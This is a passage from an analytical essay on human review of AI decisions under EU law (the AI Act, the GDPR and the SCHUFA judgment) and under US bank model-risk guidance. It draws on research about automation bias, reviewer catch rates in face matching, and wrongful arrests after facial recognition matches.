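The fourth paragraph, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires that the overseers be "enabled" to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". Like the US exemption for clinical software, the duty concerns what people are able to do. A provider can explain automation bias in the manual and supply a clear override button without knowing how often people use it correctly. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since wrong suggestions still lowered the scores of physicians in the Pakistani trial, all of whom had trained in evaluating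 AI output.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if a serious risk appears. VDE, a German technology association, includes this duty in its summary of the article. These conditions are sensible, because a recruiter with no authority to depart from the system's ranking cannot correct its mistakes, and a recruiter who has to check 500 applications in an afternoon probably won't correct them either.

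The Omnibus weakened a related duty on providers and deployers, who used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy and now have to take measures to support its development. Article 26 separately requires overseers to be competent, so a deployer cannot use the weaker literacy duty to excuse an untrained reviewer.

Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they also record their staff's final decisions, they can calculate how often staff depart from the AI's output. To calculate a catch rate, they would need to know which outputs were wrong, and Article 26 does not require them to find out.

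Before they start using a system, public bodies and some private deployers must describe their oversight measures as part of an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. The Commission published a draft questionnaire for this assessment on 16 November 2026, open for comment until 15 January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The Commission office that oversees the Act is looking for deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. The trial would be a good chance to find out whether deployers can say how often their reviewers catch errors, since describing who reviews the output reveals little about how well those reviewers do it.

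### How oversight counts towards acceptable risk

The provider can claim credit for oversight under Article 9, on risk management. It must identify the risks of a high-risk system and reduce them in a set order, much like the one in the medical device standard:

1. Eliminate or reduce each risk through design, as far as is technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add measures to mitigate and control the risks that design cannot eliminate.
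3. Give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

The provider must then judge that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable. Human review can contribute as a control measure, or through the information and training that help reviewers do their work. Article 9 also requires providers to consider the knowledge and experience they can expect of the deployer, which allows them to assume that the reviewer is competent.

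Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 500 suitable applicants a year, and the provider considers up to 300 wrongful rejections acceptable. The provider assumes that recruiters will catch half of the errors, leaving 250, so it judges the system acceptable. If recruiters actually catch 20%, 400 applicants are still wrongly rejected, which is over the provider's own limit. The provider would discover this only by testing recruiters or following up real decisions.

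No provision of the AI Act requires anyone to test how many of a system's errors the human reviewer catches. Article 9 comes closest. It requires the provider to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, and a careful provider could include the reviewer's catch rate among them, but it does not require the tests to cover the reviewer. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not the accuracy of the system and the reviewer together. Articles 14 and 26 do not set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure one.

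A regulator could still argue that a system is not "effectively" overseen if reviewers miss nearly all of its errors. That would be a reasonable reading of Article 14, but neither the provider nor the deployer has a clear duty to collect the evidence the regulator would need. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle a requirement for effective oversight.

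For most Annex III systems, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body. So the company that chooses the acceptable level of risk may also be the only one to examine its assumption about the human reviewer before the system goes on sale.

### The draft European standards

Technical standards could fill this gap. A high-risk system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements if it conforms to a "harmonized" standard, one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By late October 2026, the European Parliament counted only one finished harmonized standard, on quality management, and the rest were still under development. Ingenieros.es' *La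 Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the announcement of the first standard to 19 October.

CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft prEN 18228, went out for comment in May 2026. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers must also verify their control measures with objective evidence. That evidence can include tests and measurements, but according to a note in the draft, reviewing documents can be enough. A provider might therefore verify a human safeguard by checking that the training manual exists. An assessor might not accept this, but the draft's definition of evidence does not require testing the reviewers.

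The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, followed on 7 August, and comments closed on 7 October (DIN, the German standards body). Its contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is more encouraging, with clauses on how quickly people must react, on overload, on "Testing for automation bias" and on "Limitations on residual risk". The last clause is in the part on measures that deployers carry out, which suggests a limit on how much risk a provider may leave to its customers' staff.

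A test for automation bias would improve on Article 14, which mentions the bias only as something people should be aware of. The test could require providers to show reviewers some wrong outputs and record how many they accept. But the clause is unlikely to contain a detailed test method, because it shares a single page with the clause on awareness and the start of the part on interpreting outputs.

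The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these headings refers to approving each decision before it takes effect. Only the part on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, has a heading about preventing the use of unreviewed outputs. Providers of hiring or credit software may therefore find less guidance on ordinary human review than on alarms and stop functions.

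To save time, the standards bodies decided in 2025 that if the vote after the comment period is positive, they will publish a delayed draft without a final vote and deal with comments in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). This would bring forward standards that companies need before December 2027. However, the first published standard could still lack a minimum catch rate in its automation bias clause, even if someone pointed out the omission in September 2026.

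Outsiders may find it hard to follow these choices. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to develop the AI standards more transparently (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). In the meantime, companies can use national advice such as the oversight guide that Spain's AI supervision agency wrote as a stopgap until the standards arrive (AESIA, 2025).

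### A loan refusal and the SCHUFA judgment

EU data protection law, unlike the AI Act, gives credit for human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The restriction does not apply if a person makes the decision and the software only assists. Organizations therefore have a strong reason to put a person at the end of an automated process.

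In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice limited the credit given to human review in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information about her, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

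The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. It reasoned that the law's protection would otherwise have a gap, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender, which usually could not explain the score, could say that a person had decided. The referring German court had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

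So the restriction on the score still applies if a person at the lender makes the decision but nearly always follows the score. This is closer to an empirical test than anything in Article 14, because it depends on what the lender does with the score. The judgment sets no threshold for how often a lender may follow a score before its reliance becomes strong.

The Court's test still measures how much the score influences the lender, not how accurate the decisions are. A lender that follows 99% of scores may be relying blindly on a bad score, or may have checked each one and found 99% of them right. A lender that overrides every tenth score at random would look more independent but make worse decisions. The Court did not need to distinguish these cases because Article 22 protects people even from correct automated decisions.

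The AI Act will add further protection. Scoring individuals' creditworthiness is an Annex III use, so providers of these systems will have to meet the high-risk requirements however much discretion loan officers have. The Parliament and member states are still negotiating the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR.

### How well officials and assessors correct AI

The experiments above mostly tested clinicians. The AI Act's main list of high-risk uses covers AI used by people such as recruiters, loan officers and benefits officials, who often judge people they have never met and may never learn whether they were right.

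The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the closest test of the Act's assumptions. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some participants used a system that discriminated by gender, and others used one designed to be fair. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

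If reviewers reject wrong and correct outputs equally often, review usually makes matters worse. Let *r* be the share of outputs they reject, whatever the output's merit, and assume that there are only two possible answers. Setting both *c* and *f* equal to *r* in the earlier formula gives an error rate of

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = *p* + *r*(1 − 2*p*)

Reviewers who reject outputs indiscriminately raise the error rate whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers reject 20% of its outputs this way, the error rate rises to 23%.

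The experiment does not show that the professionals were this bad. Most of a discriminatory system's recommendations may be unobjectionable, so people could follow both systems equally often and still reject a few of the worst recommendations. Discrimination is also harder to see than a wrong diagnosis, because it may appear only when someone compares many cases. A recruiter who rejects one well-qualified woman on the AI's advice cannot tell from that case that it ranks women lower in general. Checking decisions one at a time is probably the wrong safeguard here, and statistics on the system's recommendations would reveal the problem sooner.

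The fair system led to less biased decisions, although participants' own biases still affected those decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. That is a problem for a safeguard that relies on reviewers wanting to correct the error. TechDispatch (2025), a technology publication from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists operators having "fitting intentions" among the assumptions behind human oversight.

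People may also follow advice more readily when it matches their stereotypes. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. The experiments compared how people responded to the same prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of them. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that fitted stereotypes about a group, whichever source it came from.

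The same pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which used 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, and civil servants may differ from the general public. If this explanation is right, reviewers can become more careful about a particular error after a scandal, but a provider could not rely on such events to keep them careful.

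These results also complicate the usual account of automation bias. If people trust an algorithm no more than a human expert, warning them about machines in particular may not help, because they could still follow both too readily.

Evidence from real decisions is scarcer. In the best-known example, US federal probation officers use a points-based risk assessment tool, much simpler than current AI, to decide how closely to supervise people after a conviction. Officers may override the recommended risk level. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) found that nearly all overrides moved people to a higher level, and that the adjusted levels predicted new arrests less well than the original ones.

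An officer may move someone to a higher risk level for a reason that the prediction of arrests does not capture. If a rearrest would involve a very serious crime, closer supervision could be justified even at a low probability. Supervision may also prevent the crime that would have proved the officer right. Even so, the officers' overrides did not make the predictions more accurate and put more people under stricter supervision. An agency would have been wrong to count those overrides as evidence of effective review.

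### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022) criticized rules of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 policies. Some prohibited decisions without human involvement, others stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green proposed that agencies instead justify using an algorithm at all and show that the proposed oversight works.

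The first claim is somewhat too strong. Reviewers in the medical experiments caught between a third and about 60% of the AI's errors, so they are not useless. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a policy cannot assume people will catch most errors without making too many of their own.

The second claim applies less to the AI Act than to many of the policies Green surveyed. Human review does not lower a system's risk class under the Act, so a provider must still meet the requirements on data, accuracy and documentation. This avoids the most obvious form of false reassurance. Article 9 is still open to the criticism, because a provider can call a flawed system acceptable by relying on a reviewer whom nobody has tested.

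### Responsibility and the right to contest

Defenders of the Act can fairly reply that oversight has purposes beyond catching errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which publishes TechDispatch, calls oversight "one important control" and defines it as a set of measures to minimize harm to individuals during and after a system's operation. A person who has lost a benefit may want someone to listen to them and take responsibility for the decision, even if it was right.

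EU law directly protects some of these interests. Where the GDPR allows an automated decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in many high-risk decisions. An official may also learn something from an objection that the data didn't include. For example, a benefits program might count a loan from a relative as income. A reviewer looking only at the file could miss this error every time, even though the applicant could quickly explain it.

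A catch rate measured before the decision takes effect would leave out corrections like this one and the value of having someone who must answer for the decision. Both are good reasons to require human involvement even where reviewers catch few errors, but they do not justify lowering the estimate of how many errors will occur, which is what a provider does when it counts oversight as risk reduction under Article 9.

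The two purposes can conflict. If a reviewer has two minutes per case and sees only the AI's summary, naming that person as responsible gives the applicant someone to complain to, but it may shift the blame from the provider to an employee who had little chance of finding the error. Article 26 offers some protection by requiring that reviewers have authority and support. TechDispatch also recommends giving reviewers enough time, which Article 26 does not mention.

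Regulators could measure these other purposes too, by tracking how many people contest a decision, how long they wait for an answer and how often the outcome changes. But appeals reveal only mistaken rejections, because an unsuitable applicant whom the software accepts has no reason to object. Even a rejected applicant may not think to appeal if they never learn that AI played a part.

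## Two people to confirm a facial recognition match

The AI Act's general duty of oversight does not specify a number of reviewers. For remote biometric identification, which mostly means facial recognition, Article 14(5) requires at least two. The oversight measures must ensure that the deployer does not act on a match until these reviewers, who need the necessary competence, training and authority, have "separately verified and confirmed" it, as quoted by Blue Note Logic.

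Under *Recital 17*, identification is remote if the system compares people with a reference database without their active involvement, typically from a distance. A police search of mugshots for a face from a shop's security camera fits that description. The recital excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, so a passport gate doesn't count. The European Commission also excludes a camera used to spot banned fans at a stadium entrance, since people have to step in front of it to get in. Article 14(5) would therefore not require a second check before a steward turned someone away.

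The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum when EU or national law considers two reviewers disproportionate. A country could therefore drop the second reviewer in cases where a false match can lead to someone being detained, though a police force could not exempt itself. Article 26 would still forbid police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a facial recognition search of recorded images.

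Like the rest of Article 14, the fifth paragraph sets no minimum catch rate. Two people who each catch 40% of false matches could therefore comply, just as two who each catch 95% could, if a regulator considered both pairs competent. The paragraph also does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer, although "separately" suggests they should not.

### How much a second reviewer adds

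Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, in which the two photos show different people. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the second will confirm 30% of the false matches that the first confirmed, so 9% will get past both. This would cut false matches by a factor of about 11, slightly better than the tenfold reduction that safety engineers usually credit to a chemical plant operator.

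Real errors may not be independent. Nuclear engineers have had to deal with the same problem when one operator checks another's work, and many use a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), from a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It has five levels of dependence, each with its own formula, as Yang and Park explain in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. In the table, *N* is the share of false matches that the second reviewer would miss working alone, here 30%:

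| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | Result for *N* = 30% | False matches both miss | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 30% | 9% | 11.1 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) ÷ 20 | 33.5% | 10% | 10.0 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) ÷ 7 | 40% | 12% | 8.3 |
| High | (1 + *N*) ÷ 2 | 65% | 19.5% | 5.1 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30% | 3.3 |

A single reviewer already achieves a factor of 3.3, so at complete dependence the second adds nothing. Even if each reviewer misses only 1% of false matches, the formulas predict that a highly dependent pair would miss about 0.5%, half as many as one reviewer, while an independent pair would miss 0.01%. The weights in these formulas are conventions, and Yang and Park set out to update them with experimental data. The formulas show how much dependence could matter, but a police force cannot use them to determine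 how dependent its own reviewers are.

The arithmetic also depends on people working as carefully in a pair as they do alone. If each reviewer relaxed because a colleague was also checking, and missed 55% of false matches instead of 30%, a pair whose errors were independent would miss about 30%, the same as one careful reviewer.

Requiring two confirmations also loses more true matches, because either reviewer can reject one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 matches are false and that each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. With one reviewer, 30 false matches get through and 90 true ones are lost. With two independent reviewers, 9 false matches get through and 171 true ones are lost. The second reviewer therefore stops 21 more false matches but loses 81 more true ones, which is worthwhile only if a false match does at least about four times as much harm as a lost true match. Dependence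 between the reviewers shrinks both differences in the same proportion, so the threshold stays the same.

The trade-off is easy to accept for an arrest, since police who miss a true match may find the suspect another way. It is harder to accept in a search for a missing child.

### Why two people fall for the same lookalike

Two reviewers' errors can be dependent even if neither influences the other, because some pairs of faces are harder to tell apart than others. Suppose that half of the false matches are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 50%. Each reviewer then misses 30% overall. Both miss 1% of the easy matches and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% in total, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. This is slightly worse than THERP's moderate level of dependence.

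Facial recognition makes pairs of faces that are hard to tell apart more common. Few people would mistake a random stranger for the suspect, but software that searches millions of photos returns the faces that most resemble the suspect. If the suspect is not in the database, all of those faces belong to other people. Both reviewers then look at the same lookalike, and often the same blurred camera image.

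White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how hard this makes the reviewer's job. For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million Australian passport holders and listed the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one face with an earlier photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant's photo or say it was not there.

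Passport staff who routinely used facial recognition software were right 48.1% of the time, and untrained participants 47.6%. Always answering "not there" would have been right 50% of the time. Seven specialist examiners, who compared faces in detail as a large part of their job, were right 69.1% of the time. They were less likely than the others to pick a wrong face, the error that matters most for someone falsely accused.

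Participants also made many errors on lists that did not contain the applicant, so ageing since the earlier photos were taken cannot fully explain the poor results. White and colleagues concluded that the software had found more confusable strangers in its huge database than people had found in the smaller collections used for earlier tests. Participants did slightly worse on Caucasian applicants (48.1% correct) than on others (52.3%). The researchers were not sure why, but the result fits their explanation, because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, which gave the software more lookalikes to choose from for those applicants.

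### How often one reviewer is wrong

People do better when they compare one face with another. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), 30 officers in Sydney compared live people with photos on a screen. They accepted 14% of the wrong photos and rejected 6% of the right ones. Years in the job did not predict accuracy, perhaps because passport officers rarely find out whether they were right. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the researchers chose each wrong photo from a small and diverse group of students.

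In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) gave 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of good-quality photos each. Nine of the pairs showed different people whom one of four commercial algorithms would have matched at some security setting. The volunteers accepted as matches 8.5% of the lookalikes that only a loose setting would let through, but 21% of those that also passed much stricter settings. At the strictest level, they accepted lookalikes from two of the algorithms significantly more often than those from the other two, although all four algorithms had similar accuracy.

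A better-protected system leaves reviewers with errors that are harder to detect. Edakoth and colleagues found that detection of false matches fell from 91.5% to 79% at the highest setting, so the share that people accepted more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%. Their discussion misstates this as detection falling by more than half.

Loosening the software to help the reviewer would be a mistake. The strictest range in the experiment corresponds to about a hundredth as many false matches as the loosest. Even if reviewers accept 2.5 times as large a share of them, only about a fortieth as many get past both the software and the reviewer. But the reviewer deserves less credit at the strict setting, with a risk reduction factor of about 5 instead of 12.

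These catch rates are higher than those in the medical experiments, but there are reasons to expect lower ones in practice. The photos were much better than most security footage, and the database contained only about 2,100 people. Three-quarters of the pairs were false, which may have encouraged people to answer "different". The volunteers' caution also led them to reject 33% of the true pairs, if "not sure" counts as a rejection. They did not know what the algorithm had decided, whereas a police reviewer usually looks at a pair because the software has proposed it.

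### When reviewers know the previous answer

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how knowing an earlier decision affects people's judgments of whether two faces match. They recruited 376 volunteers and analyzed the answers of 343. Some judged 12 difficult pairs of faces with no label, while others saw a label saying that a person or a computer had already judged each pair to be the same or different. The labels were unrelated to whether the faces actually matched.

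| Reviewers and task | False pairs accepted | True pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Passport officers comparing a photo with a live person | 14% | 6% |
| Volunteers judging lookalikes that pass a loose setting | 8.5% | 33% |
| Volunteers judging lookalikes that pass a strict setting | 21% | 33% |
| Volunteers judging difficult pairs without a label | 19% | 30% |
| The same task with the label "same person" | 25% | 28% |
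| The same task with the label "different people" | 17% | 34% |

The labels changed how much similarity people needed to see before they answered "same", but did not make them measurably worse at telling faces apart. Telling reviewers to ignore the software may not solve this. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which participants followed an algorithm's labels even after the researchers had told them not to.

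Labels from a person influenced volunteers as much as labels from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. So a second reviewer who sees that a colleague has confirmed a match will probably be more inclined to confirm it too. The effect in the experiment was moderate. If the first reviewer misses 19% of false matches and the second, knowing the first's answer, misses 25%, they would both miss about 4.8%, compared with 3.6% if neither knew the other's answer. Both reviewers could also miss the same hard pairs of faces, which could easily raise that figure by more. But the labels in the experiment came from strangers, and a junior analyst may find it much harder to contradict a senior colleague.

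An agency can avoid much of this influence by hiding the first reviewer's answer. It would also need to send the second reviewer some matches that the first had rejected. Otherwise the second reviewer would know that a colleague had already confirmed everything in the queue.

### What experiments with pairs show

*Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on combining reviewers. In the first experiment, 113 people judged the same 80 pairs of faces three times, on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". The researchers averaged the ratings of different people. In the second experiment, 83 people made the same judgements over three weeks.

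| Whose ratings counted | False pairs rejected, experiment 1 | False pairs rejected, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| Average of two people | 80.0% | 81.5% |
| Average of three people | 81.7% | 84.8% |

These gains are small, but averaging is more lenient than the EU rule. If one person is certain that the faces match and another hesitantly says they do not, averaging their answers gives "same", whereas under Article 14(5) the hesitant reviewer blocks the match. Requiring two confirmations would therefore stop more false matches than the table suggests, but it would also reject more true ones.

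Two people's ratings of the same pairs had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.54. This correlation can't be converted into a THERP dependence level, because it includes true pairs and correct answers, on which two competent people should agree. But complete dependence is clearly too pessimistic. Participants in the first experiment changed their own answer at least once on 36% of the false pairs, so some errors were momentary slips that a second look could correct. Two people's ratings were also less similar than one person's ratings on separate attempts, which had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.75.

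A regulator needs to know how often a second person accepts a false pair that the first has accepted. Carragher and Hancock do not report this rate, but they have published their data, so anyone could calculate it for the faces they used. An agency would still have to measure it with its own staff and with lookalikes from its own database.

Discussion can also improve accuracy. In Dowsett and Burton (2015), *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, 36 students first judged faces alone and then discussed new ones in pairs. On a difficult test, the pairs were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the better member of each pair working alone. On an easier test, the difference was not statistically significant. But replacing two separate checks with one conversation would not satisfy Article 14(5), and a confident colleague could talk someone out of a justified doubt. Reviewers could record separate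 answers and then discuss the case, as long as a rejection still counted.

The value of a second reviewer depends on how accurate they are. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) averaged pairs of ratings from 73 people, ranging from students to forensic examiners. The more similar two people's accuracy was, the more they gained from averaging, and a much weaker partner could make the pair less accurate than its better member. The same was true when the partner was an algorithm. Under the EU's two-confirmation rule, a weak second reviewer cannot let through a false match that the first has rejected, but can reject true matches while adding little protection.

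In an earlier study that UNSW (2018) describes, trained forensic examiners did better than other groups on average, but individual accuracy in every group ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 100%. A training certificate is therefore weak evidence of the competence that Article 14(5) requires, and a test on difficult faces would be better evidence.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

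Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop, a theft he had not committed. Kashmir Hill reported the case in *The New York Times* that June. More than one person had looked at the match before the arrest:

1. An image examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software. Williams's driver's licence photo was among the results, and the examiner sent it to Detroit police as an investigative lead. The accompanying report warned that it was not a positive identification. This check reduced the list to one man but missed that he was the wrong one.
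2. Police showed six photos, including Williams's, to a contractor who handled loss prevention for the shop. She picked Williams. She had not seen the theft in person, only the video, so she was comparing the same footage with a face that software had selected for its resemblance to the thief.
3. Detectives treated her choice as confirmation and Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. During questioning, he held the still next to his own face to show that he was not the man in it. He later worked out that he had been driving home from work at the time of the theft.

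The photo line-up was in effect a second review of the match, although it looked like independent evidence. The contractor would probably not count as a trained reviewer under Article 14(5). A second trained examiner might have done better, but would still have been comparing the same poor image with the same lookalike. Evidence of where Williams had been would have helped more, because any error in it would have been unrelated to his appearance.

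Similar evidence cleared Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested for check fraud in 2024 after a facial recognition match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. His complaint says police policy treated matches only as leads, and alleges that the detective did not adequately verify his identity. In November 2026 a federal judge let the lawsuit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

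A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail similarly alleges that police in North Dakota treated the match alone as sufficient grounds for arrest, as McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. If these allegations are true, the problem was that police skipped a check, and a rule requiring two reviewers would help only if police followed it.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, attributes a string of them to faulty use of the software and a lack of investigative rigor. These cases are good evidence that false matches get past the police, but they cannot show how often. A correctly rejected match leads to no arrest or lawsuit, so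 calculating the share of false matches that reviewers catch would require police to record the matches they reject as well as those they act on.

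## Bank model rules: challenging the model and tracking overrides

Bank regulators have long asked lenders to record when staff override a model's output. When a loan officer approves an applicant whose credit score was too low, or changes a model's risk rating for a company, the bank can log the override and later check whether the borrower repaid.

Banks also employ validators, who test the model itself on thousands of past loans and can have it corrected or withdrawn. They don't approve individual loans, so their work is not human review, and it catches different errors than human review does.

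Suppose a model puts the yearly risk of default for restaurants at 3% when it is really 6%. For a loan officer with 40 restaurant customers, the model would predict about one default a year, but two or three would occur on average. In about three years out of ten, the officer would see one default or none and have no reason to suspect the model. Validators can pool 800 restaurants from across the bank. The model would predict 24 defaults among them and about 48 would occur, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the loan officer may know that one of the restaurants lost its lease last week, which validators would not find in the pooled data.

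### How US regulators assess model risk

The main US guidance, SR 26-2, covers the validators' job in detail but barely covers the loan officer's. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced SR 11-7, their guidance from 2011.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition includes a credit score based on past defaults, but excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories.

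Model risk is the potential for adverse financial consequences from using models, including through decisions based on their output. The agencies build it up from three parts:

| Part | What increases it |
|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Complexity, critical or numerous assumptions, poor inputs, limited data |
| Exposure | The output matters more to the bank's business decisions, for example because it affects a larger portfolio |
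| Purpose | The bank uses the model to meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks |

Exposure and purpose together determine how material the model is. The bank then considers the inherent risk in light of that materiality. The bank may only need to list an immaterial model and watch for changes, while a more material one calls for more rigorous oversight. The agencies provide no formula or scores, so two banks could reasonably rate the same model differently.

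This account does not include review of individual decisions. Suppose two banks use the same model to approve $5 billion each of small-business loans, one automatically and the other with an officer signing off every loan. The complexity, the portfolio and the purpose are the same, so the three parts give no obvious reason to rate the second bank's model risk lower.

The second bank could seek credit for lower exposure by arguing that the model's output matters less to its decisions because officers can depart from it. This argument is fair if the officers often have good reasons to disagree and act on them. But if they approve nearly everything the model approves, the output matters as much as it does at the first bank. The agencies mention portfolio size as a measure of exposure but do not mention reviewers.

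The agencies suggest that users understand a model's limitations and supplement its output with other analysis and information, because material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. A loan officer who reads the applicant's accounts as well as the score is doing roughly that. The agencies don't say how much this practice reduces risk. They also warn that a sound model can carry high risk if people misuse it.

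### Effective challenge and outcomes analysis

The agencies rely more on what they call "effective challenge", in which objective experts analyze a model critically and get it changed where necessary. They need enough knowledge to criticize the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. They challenge the model from its development through to its monitoring in use.

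Most loan officers would fail to meet at least one of these conditions. An officer whose bonus depends on lending volume is not independent, and an officer who disagrees with the model on one loan usually cannot get the model rebuilt. The conditions suit people who judge a whole model. Still, two of them resemble the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers have competence and authority, and it would be sensible for the Act to also require that overseers have no stake in the result.

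Like the AI Act's requirements, the three conditions describe the reviewers, not what they achieve. Independent, senior and highly qualified validators could still miss a serious flaw. The guidance partly addresses this through outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If the model predicted 24 defaults and 48 occurred, the bank has evidence of an error regardless of what the validators thought of the design. It can then adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

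Outcomes analysis checks the model's predictions, but not necessarily the bank's final decisions after staff have overridden some of those predictions. A bank that compares only the model's raw outputs with defaults could find that the model predicts well, but miss that officers are making the final ratings worse by overriding it on the riskiest loans. It could also miss that officers are greatly improving on the ratings of a mediocre model.

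The agencies write that when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, quantitative outcomes analysis helps to evaluate that judgement. The same reasoning applies to an officer's judgement about a single borrower, but the agencies do not apply it there in their guidance.

### What SR 26-2 does not cover

The agencies state that SR 26-2 does not set enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe or unsound practices.

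The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks normally rely on their own internal practices, unless they have unusually many or complex models or do business beyond traditional community banking. The earlier guidance had no such threshold (Management Solutions, 2026).

The third limit matters most for current AI. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", though they expect banks to determine suitable controls through their general risk management. Suppose a bank uses a conventional model to rate a company and a language model to draft the credit memo that the loan officer reads before deciding. The guidance covers only the rating model, yet the draft could easily influence the officer more than the rating does, particularly if it leaves out a pending lawsuit.

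In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They do not appear to have issued it by early December.

Citing Reuters, Tolomia (2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve already discuss AI in every routine bank examination and ask how lenders use it in areas such as lending and sanctions screening. The agencies have mostly been gathering facts and have not required particular practices.

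### The OCC's framework for generative and agentic AI

On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for AI in banks. It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, but the term covers everything US law previously called artificial intelligence and so does not imply that the systems outperform people. The April guidance, SR 26-2, already covers conventional models, so the framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 left out.

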